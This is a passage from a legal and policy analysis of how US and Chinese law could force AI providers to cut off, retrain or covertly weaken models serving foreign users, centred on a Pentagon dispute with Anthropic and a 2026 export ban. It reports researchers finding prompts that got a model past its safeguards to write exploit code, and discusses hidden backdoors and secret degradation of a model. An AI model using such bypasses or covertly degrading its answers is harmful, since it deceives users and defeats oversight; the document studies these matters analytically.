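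Secretly weakening a service is harder to fit into the Act. A provider that kept serving the Arvenian ministry but gave it worse drafts would not be distributing anything differently. The government could try to buy the weakening as a service under a compelled contract, but no AI company openly sells such a service.

The requirement that an order promote the national defence probably wouldn't prevent the US from ordering a company to retrain or weaken its model. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical overview for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that administrations of both parties have kept expanding what counts as national defence. Title I of the Act has no gag provision like the one for national security letters, but officials could still classify an order to a company whose staff hold security clearances.

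#### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress had extended the Act only to September 2026, but EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked it on 22 October to expand oil production and refining. His memorandum relies on purchasing and financial tools, not on Title I. But past extensions gave those tools and Title I the same expiry date, so Title I is probably still in force. Anyone facing an order should check the wording of the latest extension, because a lapse would be a complete defence to a new order.

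### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from making people express views they don't hold, and it protects companies as well as individuals. If choosing how a model answers is like editing a newspaper, an order to retrain the model could be unconstitutional even if a statute authorized it.

The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere just to get the balance of views it prefers. An AI company can argue that it does more than arrange other people's speech, because it writes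 down how it wants the model to behave, including on moral and political questions, and then trains the model to behave that way.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution protects what models write, partly because of the company's rights and partly because of users' right to receive information. Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that when a model answers a question, no person with First Amendment rights is communicating, since the company neither writes the answer nor knows what it will be.

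Some justices in *Moody* had similar doubts. Justice Barrett asked whether a company that leaves its moderation to an AI tool is still making its own expressive choice. Apple made a speech argument in 2016, but it provides no precedent because no court ruled on it.

Whether the US can order a change to a model probably depends on what the change is. An order to make a model defend US trade policy would look a lot like ordinary compelled speech. An order to make it worse at finding errors in a spreadsheet has no obvious message, so a court might treat it as a regulation of conduct. If so, the First Amendment would protect foreign users better against political slant than against an unannounced loss of competence. Even where the First Amendment applies, the government can win by showing that its order is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and judges take national security seriously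 as such an interest. The right also belongs to the company, which can give it up by complying.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for these agencies were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

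#### The demand and the threat

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

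Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He never carried out the Defense Production Act threat.

The formal designations arrived on 4 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 deals with the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a military system, and section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 supply-chain law, covers "any person". That same morning, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

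#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. It sued over section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, because only that court can hear section 4713 cases.

Judge Lin blocked the California measures on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and find another supplier. She objected that the government had gone much further, apparently to punish Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and had used a label it had never before applied to an American company.

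The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

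In her final judgment in August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against a few agencies that had done little or nothing. The speech Lin found protected was Anthropic's explanation of its position to officials and the public. She did not decide whether training a model is speech.

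On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on section 4713, by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" and "deny" as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, a supplier's actions can make it a risk even if it acts openly and for honest reasons. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had deliberate, deceptive sabotage in mind. She warned that any contractor willing to enforce its contract terms could now count as a risk if the Pentagon thinks those terms unreasonable.

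The two courts' readings of the statutes are perhaps compatible, since one statute refers to adversaries and the other to anyone. Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile, because the D.C. Circuit also found no breach of the Constitution. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold pending the Washington ruling. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected an appeal against the August judgment as well.

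#### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The Pentagon had defended its label partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that it couldn't, because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. The model doesn't change on its own, and changing it means training a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they approve it. Claude Gov does score prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and they don't affect the answers.

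By the time of the judgment, the government had backed away from the claim about access. It argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". A foreign ministry might have the same worry about an American provider. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to catch such a change, although a well-hidden backdoor may be hard to find by testing.

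The finding shows that a provider can supply a leading model and keep no control over the running copy, which is encouraging for foreign customers. But it applies only to the Pentagon's arrangement. An ordinary foreign customer uses a model on the provider's own systems, where the provider can change nearly everything.

#### How well the leverage worked

The Pentagon never obtained an order to change Claude and, as far as the public record shows, never asked for one. It wanted different contract terms and threatened other measures to get them. Anthropic said the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, but it still refused. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. He argued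 that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change companies' behaviour.

Some of this pressure was lawful. Lin accepted that the Pentagon, like any customer, could insist on its own terms and buy elsewhere. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision stands, the next company to receive such a demand will know that an exclusion can survive in court, and may give in sooner.

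The dispute was about the government's own use of Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about foreign users. Nobody asked Anthropic to change what the model tells customers abroad. The surveillance limit Anthropic defended protected Americans, and Anthropic's terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A company that took a large risk over Americans' privacy might not take the same risk for an Arvenian trade ministry.

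A secret request about foreign users would also be easier for a company to grant. Anthropic's customers and staff could see what it was refusing and why, and its public criticism was central to its retaliation claim. A company that had refused without saying anything in public would have had less evidence for such a claim.

### Whether foreign users could challenge an order

The provider would be the natural party to challenge an order to change its model. If it complied instead, its foreign users would have to sue, and they would have trouble relying on the Constitution because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under it. An Arvenian official in Arvenia therefore couldn't argue that a slanted assistant violated her freedom of speech, though an American living there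 and using the same assistant might.

Foreigners do better with claims that an agency has broken a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by unlawful agency action sue, including foreigners. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block the Pentagon from designating it a Chinese military company. The Canadian province of Manitoba won a ruling against the US Interior Department in 2005 over a water project in North Dakota. Arvenia's ministry could similarly argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't authorise a retraining order.

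This route doesn't cover every order. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency", so the ministry might have to sue the department carrying out his instructions. A judge issues an All Writs Act order, so the ministry would need to join that case or ask a higher court to intervene.

The ministry would first have to show that the order had harmed it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their messages. A ministry that only suspected its assistant of giving poor advice would have the same problem. Even if the ministry found evidence, the US government could try to keep the relevant documents out of court as state secrets.

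Suing the provider is no easier. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A provider that weakened its model after an informal hint, without an order, would not have this protection. The ministry could then sue for breach of contract, but only if it could prove what the company had done and if the contract promised something about the quality of the answers.

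## How US export controls and sanctions are used to withdraw or change a model

The US government has used export restrictions at least once to bring about a change in a model used abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models. By the time it lifted the ban 18 days later, Anthropic had trained a new filter that makes the public model refuse more requests. As far as the public record shows, nobody ordered Anthropic to add the filter.

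Export-control law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Officials can use export controls or sanctions to stop a company from supplying a product, but not to order the company to redesign it. They can therefore get a model changed only by using the power to block supply as leverage.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with strict safety classifiers. US officials had helped to test those safeguards. A person close to the company said the officials had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to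 foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Sacks's account and the company's.

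The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for supplying either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had so far described their evidence only verbally.

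Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers held talks with officials almost daily.

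On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but foreign users had to keep waiting. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The end of the licence requirement did not by itself restore Mythos 5, the stronger model, to Anthropic's foreign partners, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about their access.

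### The disagreement over the risk

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two concerns are compatible, since a bypass matters more if a hostile intelligence service can open an account.

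Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities in tests. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial interest in the result. But it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that's right, it weakens the department's case for the ban it had just imposed, which was based on doubts about the old safeguards.

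Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he identified the same Center as the body that makes such assessments.

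Part of the disagreement is about what would justify a ban. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might be using. It could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first standard. The second is easier to administer and would make nearly every advanced model a candidate for control, so foreign users should expect more cut-offs if officials adopt it. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

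### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic, working closely with the government, trained a new safety classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers the blocked requests, as it does for Fable 5's other classifiers.

The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer in Nairobi who asks Fable 5 to find the fault in a login page is therefore more likely than before to get an answer from a weaker model. Within days, some users also complained of other problems, including refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The deal with the government may not have caused those refusals, because Fable 5 already had biology filters at its first release.

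Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with testing
- quick warning of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and advance copies of its threat reports
- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of these commitments extend work that Anthropic was already doing with US agencies. Lutnick gave the government's version of them in his letter lifting the ban. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three undertakings from the letter: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the US government. The third could matter to foreign users if the reports identify them. Lutnick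 added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. In June the company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so the ban hurt American customers too, and they complained. A company that knows its users' nationalities could cut off only the foreigners, and the government would face much less opposition at home to a ban of that kind.

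### Why this was leverage

The June letter required a licence, and no public account of it mentions a demand for a new classifier. The classifier came out of the bargaining that followed. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model before the ban. After the ban, the company trained the classifier and promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

Lutnick then relaxed the ban in stages. In a letter of 26 June, he said the company had addressed the risks that had led to the shutdown (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later, he explained the full withdrawal of the ban by citing "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

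Anthropic maintained throughout that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It still made its model somewhat less useful in order to block something it considered mostly harmless, which is good evidence that the ban influenced the outcome.

Anthropic might have blocked the technique anyway, since AI companies routinely patch bypasses. But with its best models offline, it had a strong reason to accept a classifier that flagged too much. It probably wouldn't have offered so many commitments in the same fortnight without the ban.

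The new classifier applied to Americans as well as foreigners, and Anthropic announced it. The June case therefore shows that the US can use a cut-off to get a model changed worldwide, but it doesn't show that the US can secretly weaken a model for one foreign ministry. Similar bargaining could still produce a secret change. The Commerce Department doesn't publish letters of this kind, and if a company gave in to the threat of one, there would be no letter to leak.

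The department could also achieve the same result more formally, through export licences. It routinely attaches conditions to them, so in principle it could let a company serve Arvenia only if the model refused certain questions there. There is no public example of such a condition on an AI model.

### Whether export-control law covers the use of a model

#### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters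 fairly often to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The June letter named a product instead of a buyer and covered every foreign national.

The letter relied first on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which restricts exports to military-intelligence users, or for military-intelligence uses, in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Under this rule, the department can require a licence by letter where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such users or be put to such uses.

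The rule concerns the military intelligence services of a few countries, and a Canadian software developer obviously doesn't work for one of them. The government's best argument for applying it to such users is that the rule also covers diversion, and that spies can reach an online model through an account registered in any country. This argument has some force, because an intelligence officer is unlikely to disclose their job when signing up. But almost anything sold online could pass through an intermediary, so the same argument would give the government power over most foreign trade. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. That omission makes the government's argument harder to assess.

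#### The power over emerging technology

The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This section deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before. The section helps the government in one respect, because it expressly allows interim controls, which can include telling a company that it needs a licence.

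However, § 4817 provides for such controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, with public notice and a chance to comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. He may be right about letters under § 744.22, but his answer is much weaker for § 4817.

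#### What the company would be exporting

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports and similar transfers. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the country. The restriction on domestic releases uses the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's own country.

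The department could be trying to control the model's weights, its answers or any use of it. Existing rules support some of these controls much more strongly than others.

| What the government might control | Who would lose access | Fit with existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Good |
| Particular answers | Users seeking technical help with a controlled item | Arguable, answer by answer |
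| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Weak |

Weights are the clearest case, but Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone wouldn't affect ordinary users, because users of a hosted model never receive them. It would, however, affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including some of those best able to fix the problem.

Export controls are harder to apply to a model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Very few answers contain such information, and the letter named the two models rather than any category of answer.

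That leaves use of the model, which is what Anthropic stopped. A release generally has to reveal the technology to the foreigner. When the department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely potential access to technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The department had also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated cloud services as outside its controls, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

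The government could reply that use can eventually reveal the technology through distillation, which means training a rival model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude, so it would struggle to deny the risk. The Harvard essay responds by comparing model answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Similarly, the possibility of distillation arguably shouldn't make every chat a release. The analogy works fairly well for foreigners in the US but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

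On the text alone, the company would probably have had the better argument about use of the model. It might still have lost, because judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

#### Published models

Section 734.7 excludes published software from the export regulations. The Harvard essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exclusion because so many people used Fable 5. But Anthropic offered the public access to a service and kept the software itself secret, so the exclusion seems a poor fit.

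It would give much more protection to an open-weight model that anyone can download without restrictions, though a letter that arrived before publication might still stop the release.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the June letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the department control "remote access" as well as exports. The department did not then consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The sponsors mostly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips online, but the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) is broader. It covers any foreign person's access over a network to an item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk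 to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House in 2026 that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". His remarks don't settle the meaning of an act passed in 2018, but they make it harder for the government to argue that everyone already understood the act to cover use over the internet.

The Senate version, S. 3519, would matter far less to most foreign users of AI models than the House version, which IAPS thinks could give the department clear authority over access to American models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only people and organisations connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. A British ministry using Claude would meet neither condition.

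The bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, and Congress might also pass it as part of the annual defence bill, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The risk of another cut-off depends partly on which definition of remote access ends up in the final text. The House definition would remove the best argument against the June order and make the threat of a cut-off more credible, but it still would not authorise the department to order a change to a model.

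#### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated and never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act and that Legion had a contractual right to use the model, as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

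The government lifted the ban a week later and Legion dropped the case, so no court decided whether using a hosted model is an export. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the dismissal followed the return of access. The Apple cases ended similarly, when the government got what it wanted before an appeals court could rule.

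A future plaintiff would also have fewer grounds to sue, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts decisions under the 2018 act from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that people normally use to challenge an agency. A customer would have to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution, and both are difficult. If bans keep lasting only two or three weeks, few cases will last long enough for a court to decide them.

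### The threat after June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary testing framework. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly so officials can check them for dangerous hacking abilities. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. When HSF Kramer wrote about it in late June, the government had not published the procedures or said exactly which models the framework would cover.

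In late June the administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and the company began with a limited group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release followed in July, after the government had previewed the models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", while Sobhan and HSF Kramer describe a request. The difference may not have mattered much to OpenAI, which had just seen a competitor lose its two best models. Most foreign users got access later, and none of these accounts describes a change to the model's answers.

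Kessler more or less confirmed in July that the framework depends on the threat of export controls. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the executive order.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, manages the government's relationship with the AI companies. In an October interview with The Information, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and said that Anthropic had come under them within two hours of refusing to pull its model. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he also mentioned past limits on exporting encryption, and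 enforcement by the Justice Department.

The Pentagon doesn't issue these letters, so Michael's statement does not commit the Commerce Department to anything. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes a broad threat to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that fail to cooperate with the government, which could cover much more than leaving a dangerous model online. A letter under § 744.22 is supposed to rest on a risk of diversion to military intelligence. A company that received one for being uncooperative could argue that the stated risk was only a pretext, and perhaps that the letter was retaliation, as Anthropic successfully argued in California in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the company would have to survive the ban long enough to make that case.

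### Sanctions

Sanctions usually name people and organisations, whereas the June letter named a product. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can block a foreign person, and American companies must then stop doing business with them. The Treasury can also restrict a type of service, as US sanctions on Russia already do for certain cloud-based services.

The best-known case involving a technology provider concerns the International Criminal Court. In 2025 the US sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The press then reported that Khan had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez recounts that Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports indicated that it had warned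 the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service entirely.

If that reporting is right, a sanction against one man put an entire international court's email at risk, and the court had little choice but to disconnect him. The episode is also a reason not to rely on a provider's first account of why a service stopped, since even a national parliament received a wrong one.

A similar order could easily affect an AI service. If the US sanctioned Arvenia's agriculture minister, an American provider would have to stop serving her, and might tell the ministry to remove her account or lose the assistant altogether. But sanctions are poorly suited to covertly weakening a model, because a provider that secretly gave the minister worse answers would still be serving her, which the sanctions forbid. The Treasury could license some service on conditions, which would give it the same kind of leverage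 as the Commerce Department.

The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), might protect some AI services from sanctions. It bars the president from using the emergency powers act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news, in any format. The Treasury has long read this exemption as covering only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, so it may not cover a chatbot's answers, which are information in the ordinary sense but are written on request.

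At least one court has read the exemption more broadly. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked part of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the videos, photos and articles that users shared on it were probably informational materials. The ban would have stopped many videos that users had not yet made. An AI company could cite the ruling, although a court might treat selling machine-generated text differently from carrying what people say to each other.

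Legion's complaint relied on the Berman Amendment, whose exemption applies only to the emergency powers act. The June order rested on the 2018 export-control act, which has no such exemption, so Legion's argument would probably have failed.

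## What Chinese law can require of models used abroad

China's security services can demand help from any Chinese company, and the statutes barely define what that help may include. No published Chinese law expressly authorises a secret change to a model used abroad. The clearest duty to retrain a model is in the content rules for chatbots, which cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Those rules still affect foreign users, because a company that trains a model to pass the Chinese tests often publishes the same weights worldwide.

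| Law | What it can order | Reach outside mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Assistance, left undefined | No territorial limit on who must help |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Disclosure | Data handled in China, wherever the user lives |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2026) | Technical support, and repair of security risks | Networks in China, including those that serve foreigners |
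| Rules on software flaws (2021) | Disclosure of flaws | Companies and researchers in China, including those whose products sell abroad |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Alteration, including retraining | None directly |

### The duty to help the security services

#### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation", though the Chinese verb can mean "request" or "require", and translators differ. Article 10 allows the agencies to use whatever methods they need, at home and abroad.

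This duty of assistance is looser than the American one in Section 702, which ties assistance to acquiring communications. Under Article 17, officers can requisition a company's communications equipment and premises and install their own equipment, as long as they restore everything afterwards and pay for any damage. The law neither mentions altering a product nor rules it out, and adding a sentence to a chatbot's hidden instructions would count as "assistance" in the ordinary sense of the word.

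The law's purposes are just as broad, since Article 2 includes economic development and "other important national interests". Information about a foreign ministry's negotiating position before trade talks with China would easily qualify. The law also does not limit the duty to assistance given inside China, so it arguably covers a Chinese company's Singapore office and certainly covers the parent company in Hangzhou.

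On paper, the agencies must respect human rights and may not exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets anyone report abuses to the authorities. But no judge has to approve a demand, and the law sets out no way for a company to challenge one in court before complying. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. It is unclear whether simply refusing a demand counts as obstruction.

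Leaking intelligence secrets carries similar penalties, which have much the same effect as a gag order. The Swedish National China Centre's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) adds that China now recognises "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could, officials think, do harm if disclosed. An engineer would have trouble knowing what she was free to talk about.

#### The Data Security Law

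Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers only the disclosure of data. When police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, they must go through "strict approval procedures" within the government, and organisations that hold the data must cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $73,500.

The law applies to data handling in China, so it covers chats that a user in Brazil sends to a server in Hangzhou. DeepSeek has stated in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. The law covers data handling abroad only if it harms China's security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations.

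Article 36 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. If Brazilian prosecutors suspected that a Chinese provider had served Brazil's finance ministry a doctored model, they would need Beijing's permission to get the server logs that could prove it. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes this as part of a worldwide change in which governments that built firewalls to keep foreign information out now use them to keep data in.

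#### The Cybersecurity Law

Article 30 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to police and state security bodies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2026). The term "network operators" includes anyone who provides services over a network, so it covers a company that runs a hosted model.

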